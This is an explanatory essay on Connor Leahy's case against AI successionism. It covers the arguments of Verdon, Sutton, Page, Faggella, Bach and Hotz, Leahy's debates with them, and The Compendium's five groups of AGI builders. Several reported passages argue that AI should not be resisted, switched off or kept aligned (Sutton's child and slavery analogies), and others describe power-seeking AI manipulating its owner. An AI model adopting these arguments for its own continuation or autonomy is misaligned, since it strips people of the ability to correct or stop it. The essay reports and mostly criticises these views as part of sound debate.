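# Connor Leahy's case against AI replacing humanity

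## The view that AI should succeed humanity

Connor Leahy is a German-American AI researcher and entrepreneur who opposes building machines that could replace humanity. He co-founded EleutherAI, a grassroots community of AI developers, then founded the AI safety company Conjecture and was its chief executive until 2026. He is now US Executive Director of ControlAI, an organisation that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task). ControlAI's profile of him, *Connor Leahy*, credits EleutherAI with the first open-source large language models, the kind of AI that runs chatbots. In an interview on the Modern CTO podcast, *Confronting Plummeting Birth Rates & Banning Superintelligence with Connor Leahy*, he warned that companies are building systems that nobody knows how to control, and that this could end in "entire human replacement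 or extinction".

In that warning, replacement is a disaster that companies cause by accident. But some researchers, founders and investors think it would be acceptable or even good for AI to replace humanity as the leading form of intelligence, a view called AI successionism. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), by the journalist Sigal Samuel, describes successionists as people who regard AI as "our rightful heir" and would hand it the world even if humans went extinct as a result. Leahy has debated the question with Guillaume Verdon and discussed it in an interview with Daniel Faggella, both of whom have made important arguments about it.

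### Four claims

Successionist arguments tend to conflate four claims: that replacement is inevitable, that it is acceptable, that it is good, and that resisting it is wrong. Someone can accept one of these without accepting the others. Elon Musk came close to accepting that replacement is inevitable, but he regretted the prospect. In August 2014 he wrote that he hoped humans were not just "the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", and that unfortunately this looked increasingly probable. A bootloader, as Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* explains, is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.

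The most developed argument for inevitability comes from effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement whose supporters want technology, above all AI, developed as fast as possible. Verdon, a physicist, introduced it on Twitter in May 2022 under the pseudonym Beff Jezos. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, posted that year, he argues from thermodynamics that matter with energy flowing through it tends to rearrange itself to capture more of that energy and turn it into entropy. On this account, life is a product of this tendency, evolution is a special case of it, and intelligence is a faster version, since an intelligent creature can spot useful patterns within its own lifetime. Verdon counts capitalism as a form of intelligence too. Systems that are better at finding resources get more of them, so he expects higher intelligence to be "naturally statistically favored". Most of the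 available energy lies outside the solar system, and he argues that intelligence will have to leave biological bodies to spread to the stars. In the line critics quote most, he therefore writes that e/acc "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", where "substrate" means the material a mind runs on.

Even if all the physics is right, it gives only a tendency over very long stretches of time and doesn't guarantee anything about this planet or this century. It also gives no reason to help that tendency along. Verdon supplies one by calling the tendency the "will of the universe" and proposing to follow it. A reader who replied beneath the post asked him to imagine a doctor who declines to treat a middle-aged woman's cancer because the universe wills her nutrients back into the soil, and I think most people would reject that doctor's reasoning.

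The doctor's ecology could be flawless and the advice would still be terrible.

Richard Sutton also argues from AI's inevitability to the conclusion that people should welcome it. Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and helped found reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and reward. In the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, he calls AI "the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe", "in which case" people should embrace it with courage and pride. That conclusion needs a further argument, because people do not usually embrace things merely for being unavoidable.

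Sutton's argument for succession begins with the claim that losing humanity could be acceptable. In a 2015 talk he asked his audience to suppose that everything fails and AI kills everyone, and then asked whether it was "so bad that humans are not the final form of intelligent life". Landymore, in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, reports that Sutton told the Wall Street Journal in an interview ten years later that there is nothing sacred about humankind, that most species die out, and that humans are the most interesting part of the universe only for now. Sutton said he would accept the loss of humanity if it really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be: "I think it would be OK." He did not say that humanity is holding the universe back.

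A researcher from a major AI company gave Samuel a more relaxed version of this view over drinks. He said the human spirit will live on in AIs because humans wrote the text they were trained on, and that "on the cosmic level" he was okay with nobody surviving. This is little consolation, since a sealed library would preserve the text just as well.

Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, went further and called the change good. The physicist Max Tegmark recalls in his book *Life 3.0* that Page, at Musk's birthday party in 2015, described digital life as a "natural and desirable next step" for the cosmos. When Musk disagreed, Page accused him of speciesism, or giving a being more moral weight merely because of its species. The charge has force, because anyone who thinks an animal's pain counts already accepts that species is not all that matters, and it is hard to see why a digital mind that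 could suffer or flourish should count for nothing because it is made of silicon. But giving digital minds equal consideration would not mean giving humans any less. To justify replacement, Page would also have to assume that digital minds would be worth more than humans, or that the two could not live side by side.

Faggella, an AI market researcher, tries to supply that premise. He uses the term "worthy successor" for an AI so capable and morally valuable that humanity should willingly hand it the future. As Vox reports his argument, the capacity for experience and moral value is a flame, perhaps the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and humanity is the torch that carries it at present. Nothing guarantees that humans are the best possible torch, and an AI might carry the flame much further, with kinds of bliss and moral value that people cannot imagine. If so, Faggella asks,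 shouldn't we let it? The alternative, he told an audience in New York, is to tie all moral aspiration forever to "23 chromosomes". Total utilitarianism, the theory that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing, strengthens this case. If digital minds can be happy, and computers can run vastly more of them than there could ever be humans, then a future of digital minds could contain more total wellbeing than a human one.

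Faggella sets conditions for a successor that many possible AIs would fail. It must be more capable and intelligent than humans, and it must be able to extend moral value beyond what humans can reach. It must also be conscious, since an unconscious machine would put the flame out. The Trajectory's *Joscha Bach* says Faggella's podcast series on the subject looks for posthuman intelligences that "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". By these standards, losing control to whatever system a company happened to build first could be as much of a catastrophe for Faggella as for anyone else.

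He and Verdon disagree here. Verdon tells his readers not to worry about "zombie" superintelligence, which would be intelligent but not conscious, because evolution will favour conscious minds over it. This claim has little support, though much depends on it. Scott Alexander, in *Should The Future Be Human?*, notes that human consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves, that existing AIs have nothing resembling them, and that it is unclear whether minds built by deep learning would need them. Alexander would also want a successor to consist of distinct individuals and to care about art, science and philosophy. Some of these traits would come with almost any goal. Even a machine bent on making paperclips would study physics, to make better paperclip machines. Other traits might never appear. If competition determines the successor, as e/acc proposes, it will select for the ability to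 win, and the successor may not meet Faggella's conditions.

Samuel makes a more fundamental objection to Faggella. She writes that value is always value to someone, and nobody assigns it from a cosmic vantage point. If she is right, the question of which successor is best has no answer independent of the interests of those who ask it. A successionist can reply that future digital minds would be someone too, but that reply works better for minds that already exist than for minds people have yet to decide whether to create.

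Verdon and Sutton give different reasons for thinking it wrong to resist succession. Verdon calls attachment to the human form "anthropocentric" and expects later generations to see it as people now see the belief that the sun circles the earth. He adds that humans would not exist if every ancestral species had been able to fear and prevent its offshoots. Sutton's case is more moral. In a July 2023 keynote titled "AI Succession", he said that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession". He told the Journal that creating AI is like having a child, and asked whether a parent would want a button to switch the child off for misbehaving. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he has also argued that keeping powerful AIs as slaves would be unethical. That argument directly opposes alignment, the effort to make an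 AI's goals and behaviour match what people intend or value.

The slavery argument is the hardest of these to dismiss, but it depends on the AI having interests that a master could violate, and it applies only to machines that someone has built. A society that declined to build superintelligence would have none to enslave, so a person could accept everything Sutton says about slavery and still favour a ban. His political argument does bear on a ban. NUS News, the news service of the National University of Singapore, reports his view that calls for centralised control of AI are rooted in fear, and that central authorities may abuse the power or turn authoritarian. A person could share that worry without caring whether AI replaces humanity.

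### Succession and transhumanism

Transhumanism is the view that humans should use technology to transform their own bodies and minds. It shares some supporters and vocabulary with successionism, but transhumanists hope to go on living themselves, perhaps for centuries or as software. Verdon says that e/acc, unlike transhumanism, has no special loyalty to biology.

*Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) recounts an interview in which the columnist Ross Douthat asked the investor Peter Thiel whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel hesitated for so long that Douthat remarked on it, then answered yes. He added that he wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and entire bodies. The hesitation drew attention, but Thiel was describing the transformation of humans, not their replacement by AI.

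Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and fierce critic of both camps, thinks the distinction is real but that journalists make too much of it. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, separates people who want autonomous AIs to displace humanity, "like an invasive species", from people who want posthumans (beings descended from or created by humans that are no longer human) to be transformed versions of themselves. Torres puts Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, in the second group because he has argued that people must merge with machines to survive. Some transhumanists expect ordinary humans to live alongside the posthumans. Torres finds this implausible because unmodified people would be useless to their superiors and would use up resources, so they would not last. That may be a fair prediction of where transhumanism would lead, but it does not show that people who hope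 for coexistence want replacement.

Several of the main figures hold views that could count as either succession or transhumanism. Sutton's stated aim in 2022, according to Amii, the Alberta institute where he is chief scientific adviser, was to understand intelligence well enough to "create (or become)" beings of greater intelligence, which covers both succession (creating them) and transhumanism (becoming them). A biologist whom Samuel met wanted humans to merge with AI and then let the AI direct its own evolution. He expected only a select group of people to make it through, so for everyone else the merger would be hard to tell from replacement.

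### How common the view is

Nobody knows how many people think AI should succeed humanity, and the published evidence is poor. In a Wall Street Journal essay of October 2025, David A. Price called them the "cheerful apocalyptics". He was used to two camps, optimists who thought alignment would be no problem and "doomers" who wanted a time-out, and was surprised to meet people who asked what the big deal was. The closest thing to an estimate in Landymore's account of the essay is from Jaron Lanier, a virtual-reality pioneer and critic of Silicon Valley, who told Price that the number of believers "is small" but that they hold positions of great influence. Lanier is well placed to hear such talk, but he opposes the view, and "small" could mean forty people or four thousand.

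Samuel argues that the view is not a fringe one, citing Faggella's invitation-only symposium on the worthy successor, which she attended at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. The guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that shape US policy on AI. When Brad Carson, a former congressman, said that AI should remain a tool for human flourishing, Faggella told him that this was "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you". But that remark suggests that the view is a fringe one, at least in numbers. Attendance also proves little about belief, since Carson attended too, and some guests were transhumanists or did not use the successionist label. Samuel could name only the keynote speakers, so readers cannot check who the other guests were or how senior they were.

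She also lists powerful people with e/acc sympathies. The investor Marc Andreessen named e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints", and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his social media biography and invested in Verdon's company. This is good evidence that they favour fast AI development, but much weaker evidence that they want AI to replace humanity. Andreessen's published case for AI is that it will benefit humans by improving everything they care about.

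Other estimates also lack firm evidence. Online discussions have put the share of AI developers who hold this view at 5 to 10 per cent, without citing a survey. Kulveit, in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, describes the view as one way for people to relieve the discomfort of working on something dangerous, and as less common than excuses such as "it's better if the good guys develop AGI" (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do the intellectual work humans do). He expects such ideologies to spread. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, writes that practically none of the world's 8.3 billion people want digital beings to take over, but cites no poll.

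Musk, whom Page once called a speciesist, is the best-known person critics now count as a successionist. On 5 October 2026 he wrote on X that propagating superintelligence to the stars "is a great success condition for a biological bootloader". In 2014 he had used the same metaphor to express a fear. President Trump had ordered that artificial intelligence be called "Super Intelligence", and Pearl (2026) reported in *Elon Musk Fully Surrenders to Trump on 'Super Intelligence'* that Musk had just adopted the term and agreed to rename one of his companies to match. When another user pointed out that Musk had been using the term since 2014, he replied with the bootloader remark.

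Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, took Musk's bootloader remark to mean that the world's richest man was "ready to replace humans with machines". Dean Ball of OpenAI likewise took Musk to be claiming that people are building a "successor species". IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) read the remark more mildly, as Musk recasting his old warning while keeping his concerns about AI safety. A bootloader stops running when it finishes but, as Arena Magazine points out, is not necessarily deleted. The metaphor is therefore compatible with humans surviving as bystanders to a future that something else directs. Successionism in the sense used here requires only that AI take over as the leading form of intelligence, not that humans go extinct, so even that outcome would come close to it if Musk meant the remark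 as a goal.

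## Debates over human values, 2023 and 2024

Leahy argued about the future of humanity in three long debates on Machine Learning Street Talk, a podcast and video show about AI hosted by Tim Scarfe. He first debated Joscha Bach, a cognitive scientist and AI researcher. The final recording, *Joscha Bach and Connor Leahy* (2023), came out on 19 June 2023, after a rougher live version. Later that summer he debated George Hotz, an entrepreneur who first became famous for hacking the iPhone. His debate with Verdon, *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer* (2024), appeared as a podcast on 3 February 2024.

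None of the three men wanted AI to kill anyone, but each was willing to see machines overtake humans with much less assurance than Leahy wanted about what would happen to humans afterward.

People can object to AI replacing humanity on factual or moral grounds. The factual objection is that the AI that companies would actually build would probably be indifferent to humans and might have no value of its own. The moral objection is that even a wise, conscious and kind AI would have no right to push people aside. Good enough engineering would remove only the factual objection. Leahy mostly makes that one, and adds bluntly that he wants humans to survive.

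### Bach: are preferences enough?

Bach thinks general intelligence belongs to civilisations, since no individual could get very far alone. According to Machine Learning Street Talk's summary, he thinks AGI may spread into every part of the world, including human minds and bodies, and that people and AGI could live in harmony if they developed a shared purpose. He considered global control of AI unrealistic. He also argued that individuals determine their own values, so nobody can write down "human values" and align a machine with them.

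Leahy agreed that it would be good if everyone had a fully aligned AGI in their pocket. "But that doesn't happen by magic," he said. Someone has to work out how to build it, and "if you don't do that, you die, Joscha, you die."

Bach responded at length when an interviewer read this passage to him in The Inside View's *Joscha Bach on how to stop worrying and love AI*. He said that he expected to die within about thirty years anyway, and that everyone now alive is certain to die without AGI but might not with it. He also thinks humanity will die out by default, and compares it to locusts in swarming mode.

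Bach's answer conflates the death of each person with the death of everyone at once. A man who will be dead in thirty years can still care a great deal whether his children will be alive then, and Bach does. He told the same interviewer that he mostly tries to survive until his kids are out of the house. His point about delay is better. If AGI could cure ageing, people would die because it was postponed, and Leahy would have to weigh those deaths against the risk.

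Leahy and Bach disagreed less about the factual objection than it seemed. Bach agreed that good AGI would not happen by magic. He expected the first systems to be stupid, like golems that follow whatever script someone puts under their tongue, and he would leave decisions to AI "only if we make the AI right". He thought nobody was doing the most important safety research, on machines that can share purposes with people.

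Their real disagreement was about what makes survival worth wanting. As Bach recalled it, Leahy argued that he prefers that neither he nor his mother die or suffer, that other people have other preferences, and that everyone has to negotiate. Bach accepted that you cannot derive an "ought" from an "is", since murder is not good just because people commit it. But he denied that you can therefore "just posit a preference". A thief does not justify stealing by saying that he likes chocolate. Preferences can also change. A parent who hates the dentist may still come to want the children to go, because their health requires it. Bach's own test is to ask how we would behave if we had to live with one another for eternity.

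The dentist example supports Leahy's position more than Bach's. Facts about teeth change the parent's mind only because the parent already wants healthy children, so the parent is using one preference to correct another. But Bach is right that "I prefer it" will not move somebody who prefers something else, such as Bach himself. He once wrote that he does not want to die but wants "our mind children to live even more". He meant AIs regarded as humanity's offspring, which he expects to be more lucid than people. When the interviewer asked whether he cared about them more than about his actual children, he said he cared about all his children.

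The argument stalls here because Leahy wants his family to live, Bach wants the mind children to live even more, and under Leahy's account of morality, the two men can only settle this by bargaining.

### Hotz: would the machines care?

Hotz began by agreeing with Leahy that humanity was in deep trouble. He said computers were improving quickly while people hardly changed, and he saw no reason why the machines would stop at the human level. But he said he feared a government or company having a superintelligence when he did not, rather than superintelligence itself. A farmer rules his chickens because he is more intelligent than they are, and Hotz did not want to be ruled in the same way. His remedy was to give everyone powerful open-source AI, so that no single person or machine could dominate.

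Leahy shared the fear of misuse. He thought a controllable superintelligence in the hands of a sadist could be worse than extinction. But he doubted that anyone would get far enough to misuse one. He expected that unless researchers solved some very hard technical problems, superintelligences would fight or cooperate among themselves while "humans just get cut out entirely". He compared humans to chickens that a farmer keeps for their meat. If the farmer finds a better source of meat, there may soon be no chickens. He added that horses also fared badly once people stopped using them for transport.

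Leahy argued that most goals are easier to reach with more energy, resources and intelligence, and by staying alive, so he expects a powerful AI to seek these things whatever its ultimate goal. Similarly, a chess program built only to win will usually favor a queen over a pawn without being programmed to prefer queens, because a queen can do nearly everything a pawn can and much more. Keeping humans around would take some of the AI's energy and resources, and by default it would have no reason to use them that way.

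Hotz first objected that humans seek power because evolution made them fight for billions of years, and AI will have a different history. Later he conceded the point about optimisers but denied that seeking power means getting it. He said that he seeks power himself and that people constantly thwart him. Leahy replied that Hotz would succeed if he were a hundred times smarter. Hotz answered that this would be true only if everyone else stayed as they were.

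That is a good reply to the fear that one AI will rule all the others, but a balance of power among AIs does not protect humans. Leahy had already described a world of many competing superintelligences with no people in it.

Hotz expected an AI on his own computer to be on his side. Leahy asked whether he could make an equally good version of LLaMA 65B, a language model released by Meta, that no user could trick into breaking its rules. Hotz said he could not, but that this was a different problem. He compared it to a chess program, which is still trying to win even when it loses. Leahy agreed that this was a good distinction. It is less reassuring than it sounds, though, because Hotz also admitted that a stronger AI could manipulate his.

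Leahy then asked why a power-seeking AI would not manipulate its owner. Hotz said he would treat it as a friend, let it be free and lobby for its rights, and that it would have no reason to kill him unless he held it back. Leahy pointed out that keeping Hotz alive would hold it back, since he needs food and space. Hotz answered that he could fend for himself and was ready to die when he no longer could. Leahy was not ready to die, but he told Hotz that he respected the consistency of the position.

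"I expect AI will just not care how nice you are to it," Leahy said. He thought the hard technical problem was giving a machine the values and emotions it needs to care about someone. If Hotz could explain how to make an AI "that cares about you and loves you", Leahy would congratulate him on solving it. Hotz doubted that anyone could, and proposed being nice and hoping for the best.

Leahy's claim that machines cannot be assumed to care about humans is stronger than it may look, because he only needs them to be indifferent, not hostile. But his argument applies most directly to systems that pursue a goal hard. Both men thought GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, posed no existential danger by itself, but they were alarmed by the idea of building on such a model with the methods of MuZero, a DeepMind program that mastered games without human examples. Their debate could not settle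 how much care a system picks up from human writing, or whether that care would survive such training, because these are empirical questions.

Leahy said less about why replacement would be wrong if the AI did turn out well. Trying to bring the conversation back to practical strategy, he said, "I like my family. I like humans," and added, "I'm not gonna justify this on some global beauty, whatever." Hotz suggested that putting electrodes in everyone's brain, set to maximise reward, would meet Leahy's stated requirements, since his friends would be alive and there would be no war or suffering. Leahy disagreed, saying that he is not a utilitarian and has "vague aesthetic preferences over reality". Many people, he argued, want struggle or heroism to exist, so their wants go beyond their own sensations.

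Leahy never told Hotz that a worthy AI would have no right to displace people, and he did not defend the human body as it is. He said that he and his friends might be cyborgs in fifty years, and that transhumanists who wanted to fly off into space should be free to go. The good future he described included AGI, provided it was aligned and distributed energy and matter among people on terms they had agreed to.

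Leahy came closest to a moral objection when he talked about trade. He said that people want different things, and that the aim should be for each person to spend their own resources on what they value. This principle could support an argument against succession that Leahy did not make. By that argument, someone who wants to hand the future to machines may give up their own share of it but not everyone else's, even if the machines are wonderful.

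In his debate with Hotz, Leahy mentioned people who want AI to replace humanity only as a security risk, and did not address their arguments. He spoke of a "small subset" of e/acc supporters who say that a glorious AI race should replace all humans, and asked what they would do with a dangerous algorithm if its discoverer posted it online for anyone to use. Hotz thought the government was more likely to kill everyone. He also pointed out that terrorists use the messaging app Signal, which he and Leahy both think is good for the world.

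The debate reached an impasse over freedom. Leahy imagined a universe-destroying device that anyone could build from kitchen tools, and said he thought people could agree not to build it. Hotz believed that agreement on such a scale would require an unbelievable degree of tyranny, and said "I'd rather die". Leahy replied that people who join a pact give up some liberty without becoming slaves. Better evidence about AI would not have changed either man's view much, because they disagreed about how much survival matters relative to liberty.

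### Verdon: does physics tell us what to want?

Leahy's debate with Verdon came to focus on what people should value. According to the chapter list in Machine Learning Street Talk's episode notes, they first discussed whether society should ban any technology at all, with leaded petrol as a test case. They then considered a hypothetical method of collapsing the "false vacuum". Some physicists have speculated that empty space is not in its lowest energy state, in which case a collapse to a lower one would destroy everything it reached. After that they discussed dangerous aliens, tolerance for risk, and growth as opposed to value, before reaching the distinction between "is" and "ought" about fifty minutes in.

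Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, took detailed notes on the debate. In his condensed version of one exchange, Verdon says e/acc is about maximising free energy (energy available to do work), not entropy. Leahy then asks whether e/acc should want to collapse the false vacuum.

Some listeners thought this was a cheap trick. Leahy gets an opponent to put his goal into words, one complained, and then pushes the words to an absurd extreme. Ordinarily that would be unfair, since someone who values growth need not value it above everything. But another listener pointed out that Verdon presents his values as a consequence of physics, and physics does not make reasonable exceptions. He had in mind the Crooks fluctuation theorem, a result Verdon relies on. It compares the probability of a process with the probability of the same process running backwards:

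P(forward) / P(backward) = e^σ

Here σ is the entropy produced, in units of Boltzmann's constant. If σ is 10, the forward process is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse. The formula contains no extra term for outcomes that people would hate. (A third listener asked how anyone would harness the energy from a collapsing vacuum, which is a fair question if only usable energy counts.)

The more serious problem is that the theorem contains no term for outcomes people would like. Even if matter does tend to rearrange itself as Verdon describes, he still needs the premise that people ought to promote whatever the universe tends to do, and no experiment could establish that. The philosopher David Hume complained in the eighteenth century that writers on morals move from "is" to "ought" without explaining the step, a gap sometimes called Hume's guillotine.

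Entropy increases whether the world builds superintelligence or bans it, so the second law of thermodynamics gives no reason to prefer one over the other. An accelerationist may say that the speed of energy use is what matters, but a forest fire uses up a forest's energy much faster than the living forest does. He can reply that living things, given millions of years, will capture far more energy than any fire. That may well be true, but it doesn't show that anyone should want it to happen.

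Leahy seems to accept much of the physics. He sees life as a process that "rides entropy", according to the notes to a behind-the-scenes episode of 21 April 2024, which includes footage and interviews from the day of the debate. On this view, life depends on the flow of energy but can still steer, like a surfer on a wave.

According to the same notes, he separates three aspects of morality: epistemological, decision-theoretic and aesthetic. The terms suggest questions about what is true, how to act given one's beliefs and goals, and what one wants. Thermodynamics can help with the first two by showing which plans will fail. But Leahy told Hotz that aesthetics are subjective, and if that is right, people cannot derive their goals from physics.

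One possible answer from Verdon is that values which hold back growth tend to disappear, because the people who hold them lose out to others. This is a real constraint that anyone who wants humanity to last should take seriously. But losing a competition does not show that the loser was wrong, any more than being wiped out by a plague shows that a village had bad values.

Verdon could instead drop the cosmic justification and say that growth is good because it is good for people, as he sometimes does. In AlphaGrowth's *e/acc explained by @BasedBeffJezos* (2024), a conversation recorded the day after the podcast appeared, he says he wants progress "as measured in terms of the scope and scale of civilization". He also hopes for technologies that "will benefit us most and will engender maximal growth". Here he treats human benefit and growth as if they always went together, but his dispute with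 Leahy is about what should happen if they conflict. A reader's comment under Mowshowitz's earlier post, *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, reports that Verdon has also said that a world with less consciousness in it would have less value. That is a respectable moral view, but it does not follow from thermodynamics.

His best answer is an appeal to humility. Nobody knows in detail what a good future looks like, so it may be wiser to let many people experiment, trade and compete than to let a few choose for everyone. This argument does not derive values from physics, and Leahy ought to find it attractive because he thinks people should pursue different aims with their own resources. But markets respond to those who can pay and produce. If machines come to do nearly all of both, markets could keep working well but no longer serve people.

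Verdon can also use Hume's argument against Leahy. If no fact about the universe shows that people should want growth, then no fact shows that they should want humans to survive either, and Leahy admits this when he says he simply likes humans. But Verdon needs to give listeners a reason where Leahy doesn't, because Leahy appeals to a wish most of them already have, and Verdon asks them to give up some of it in favour of a larger process. Leahy still has no argument against someone who truly prefers the machines, a limit that also showed in his debate with Bach.

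Mowshowitz found the two men's worldviews surprisingly similar, and close to his own. His main complaint about Verdon was that he kept moving from a reasonable claim to a much stronger one and then retreating, sometimes insisting that e/acc asked for only the modest version. At least once, Verdon plainly admitted that free energy and growth were not his only ultimate values. That admission answers the false vacuum objection, but it also means that he needs some other standard for deciding when growth should give way.

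Mowshowitz called Leahy's position consistent but relatively extreme, and found some of his questions "somewhat gotcha-like". Leahy spent far more of the first two hours examining Verdon's views than defending his own. Mowshowitz also thought Leahy blundered by bringing up violence while arguing that societies must set limits on competition. Verdon later accused Leahy of calling for violence. Mowshowitz considered this nonsense, because Leahy was describing how every state enforces its laws, but the remark was unnecessary and gave Verdon an opening. One of Mowshowitz's readers worried more generally that Leahy's combative public manner would hurt the cause of AI safety.

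Verdon also asked Leahy questions that Mowshowitz considered excellent, many of which lack good answers. In the next day's conversation, the question he presses hardest is who would keep a central authority in check if governments gave it control over AI. People who want such an authority, he says, "never have an answer for it". Verdon and Leahy had spent more than half an hour on institutions and regulation, and the behind-the-scenes notes mention a need for "dynamic, competent, and incorruptible institutions". That phrase describes the institutions Leahy would need, but not how anyone would get them.

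Verdon answers that society already knows how to restrain things more intelligent than any individual. A corporation can design a headset that no single engineer could, and trade keeps the corporation roughly in line with what people want. But corporations are made of people and need workers and customers, while a superintelligence might need neither.

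## How The Compendium classifies the builders of AGI, late 2024

In late 2024, Leahy and four co-authors used a chapter of *The Compendium* to try to explain who was building AGI and why. *The Compendium* is a long online document about the danger that AGI will wipe out humanity, written for readers who know nothing about the subject.

The other authors are Gabriel Alfour, Andrea Miotti, Chris Scammell and Adam Shimi. Alfour met Leahy in the EleutherAI community and founded Conjecture with him in 2022, according to the Clearer Thinking podcast, which interviewed him. He also advises ControlAI, where Miotti works. Leahy had the idea for the document and recruited the others, but he stressed that it was a team project and that he had probably not contributed the most, in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI* (22 November 2024).

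In the summary of The Compendium, Leahy, Alfour and colleagues write that "well-resourced, ideologically motivated individuals" are driving a race between companies to build AGI, that Big Tech now backs them, and that nations soon will. The ideology consists of two beliefs: that AI will give extreme power to whoever builds it first, and that building it is the main quest of our era. Neither belief is successionism, since someone could hold both and want humans to run the galaxy forever. The Compendium's argument for the danger doesn't depend on successionists, because Leahy and his colleagues expect a superintelligence to reshape the world without caring what happens to people, as Leahy had told Hotz.

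Leahy also had a political purpose, which was to "drive a wedge" between two groups of AI safety advocates. He thinks some want AGI as long as the right people build it, while others want to stop it, and that they wrongly take each other for allies. He said that policymakers in Washington hear from safety advocates that AI could kill everyone, ask whether they should ban it, and are told no. This purpose gave Leahy and his co-authors a reason to draw sharp lines between their categories, though it doesn't make the classification wrong. They told one early reader, who complained that the prologue made AI builders sound deliberately evil, that they had chosen its adversarial tone on purpose.

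### The five groups

Leahy explained the classification in an interview with Gus Docker. He had compared AI companies to tobacco and oil companies, which played for time by spreading doubt about the harm they did. Docker objected that tobacco companies want money, whereas the AGI companies also seem to want to create a beautiful world. Leahy agreed. He said that before the current excitement, a Wall Street analyst could not have made sense of the race, because it has a deep ideological and even religious side. He then divided the builders into utopists, Big Tech, accelerationists, zealots and opportunists, and warned that the groups overlap a lot.

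Utopists think AGI will let them create a utopia for humanity, and that they must build AGI because they are the good guys. Leahy put Anthropic and many people at OpenAI in this group, naming Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist. He also included effective altruists, whose movement tries to work out how to do the most good. He considers utopists the biggest problem, because a good enough utopia can seem to justify anything that brings it closer. His example was FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder supported effective altruism and went to prison for fraud. The founder's fraud shows where such reasoning can lead, but it is not much evidence about how Amodei reasons.

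Leahy had a more specific complaint about Sam Altman. In a 2015 blog post, Altman described superhuman machine intelligence as a grave threat to humanity's survival. Leahy says that Senator Richard Blumenthal later quoted the line at a hearing, assuming it referred to jobs, and that Altman went along with him. If so, Altman let a senator misunderstand the greatest risk of Altman's work. But the story doesn't show his motive, since either a utopist who feared regulation or someone who only wanted to protect his company might have kept quiet.

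Leahy said that Big Tech wants power and understands that AI means power, whether or not it believes in utopia. In his account, a few idealists running small companies started the race. Then Google backed DeepMind, Microsoft backed OpenAI and Amazon backed Anthropic, and the giants now supply most of the resources. He thought they were gradually absorbing the utopists. Docker wondered whether that might be good news, since a company after profit could settle for selling a useful chatbot. Leahy said it would be if AGI were far off, because such companies are more predictable and therefore easier to regulate. But if AGI is close and the utopists have convinced Big Tech of it, "you're in really, really big trouble".

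Leahy described accelerationists as basically libertarians who regard technology as a moral good and think anything in its way must be bad. He named nobody in this group and did not say how much influence it has.

Zealots are the successionists, who expect AI to replace humanity and think that would be good. Leahy said they believe this either because they see AI as a superior species or because they think humanity is evil and deserves to die. He named Page, Sutton and Jürgen Schmidhuber, another well-known AI scientist, and called the camp relatively small. His evidence was that Page had accused Musk of speciesism. That is good evidence about Page, but Leahy offered nothing to show that any of the three hates humanity. Sutton bases his case for succession on what AI might become rather than on what people deserve.

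Opportunists turn up wherever there is money and power. Leahy said they were in blockchain before AI and have no particular loyalty to AGI.

### The race between nations

Leahy thought that by late 2024 the utopists had moved on from Big Tech to governments. Anthropic and some people at RAND, an American think tank, were promoting what they called the entente strategy, under which the United States would build AGI before China. Supporters of racing often treat the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Leahy replied that if China races, everyone dies, and that America racing too would only make this happen slightly sooner.

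This is right if nobody can control an AGI that comes out of a race, but it may be wrong if there is a moderate chance of control. Suppose an American values a controlled American AGI at 1, a controlled Chinese one at 0.5 and extinction at 0. If China builds AGI alone and has a 50 per cent chance of controlling it, the expected value is 0.25. If America joins the race with an even chance of winning, and the hurry cuts the chance of control to 40 per cent, the expected value is 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30, so racing looks better. If the hurry cuts it to 30 per cent, the expected value is 0.225 and racing looks worse.

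Leahy and the utopists therefore disagree largely about how likely control is. He complained that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued at length that AGI was coming but said little about alignment except that people would muddle through. The calculations also leave out the possibility that neither country builds AGI, which Leahy thinks people dismiss too quickly. He compared the race to a nuclear war, which no one can win.

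### Where four people fit

Page counts as a zealot because of what he said to Musk. He also belongs with Big Tech, since he co-founded Google, which bought DeepMind in 2014. The two categories can overlap because one is defined by belief and the other by type of company. Page has also had more influence than the size of the zealot camp would suggest. *Timeline of the AGI Movement* (2026), an ideological history from the Buddhism and AI Initiative, reports that a conflict with Page over the future of AGI made Musk warier of Google, and lists this among the reasons Musk founded OpenAI with Altman. If that is right, Page sped up the race partly by alarming Musk into starting a competitor.

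Sutton best fits the zealots group, although he accepted the loss of humanity only conditionally. He has no giant company, so his influence comes from his research and reputation.

Verdon is the obvious accelerationist, but his lack of any particular allegiance to biology puts him at least close to the zealots. Kulveit quotes his thermodynamic argument as an example of the ideas that make AI succession seem legitimate. But Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* reports that Verdon gives existential catastrophe from AGI a "zero or near zero probability". If he means that humans will be safe, he is an ordinary accelerationist, but if he means that their replacement would not count as a catastrophe, he is a zealot. Marc Andreessen is more clearly an accelerationist, because he writes that AI will not destroy the world and may save it.

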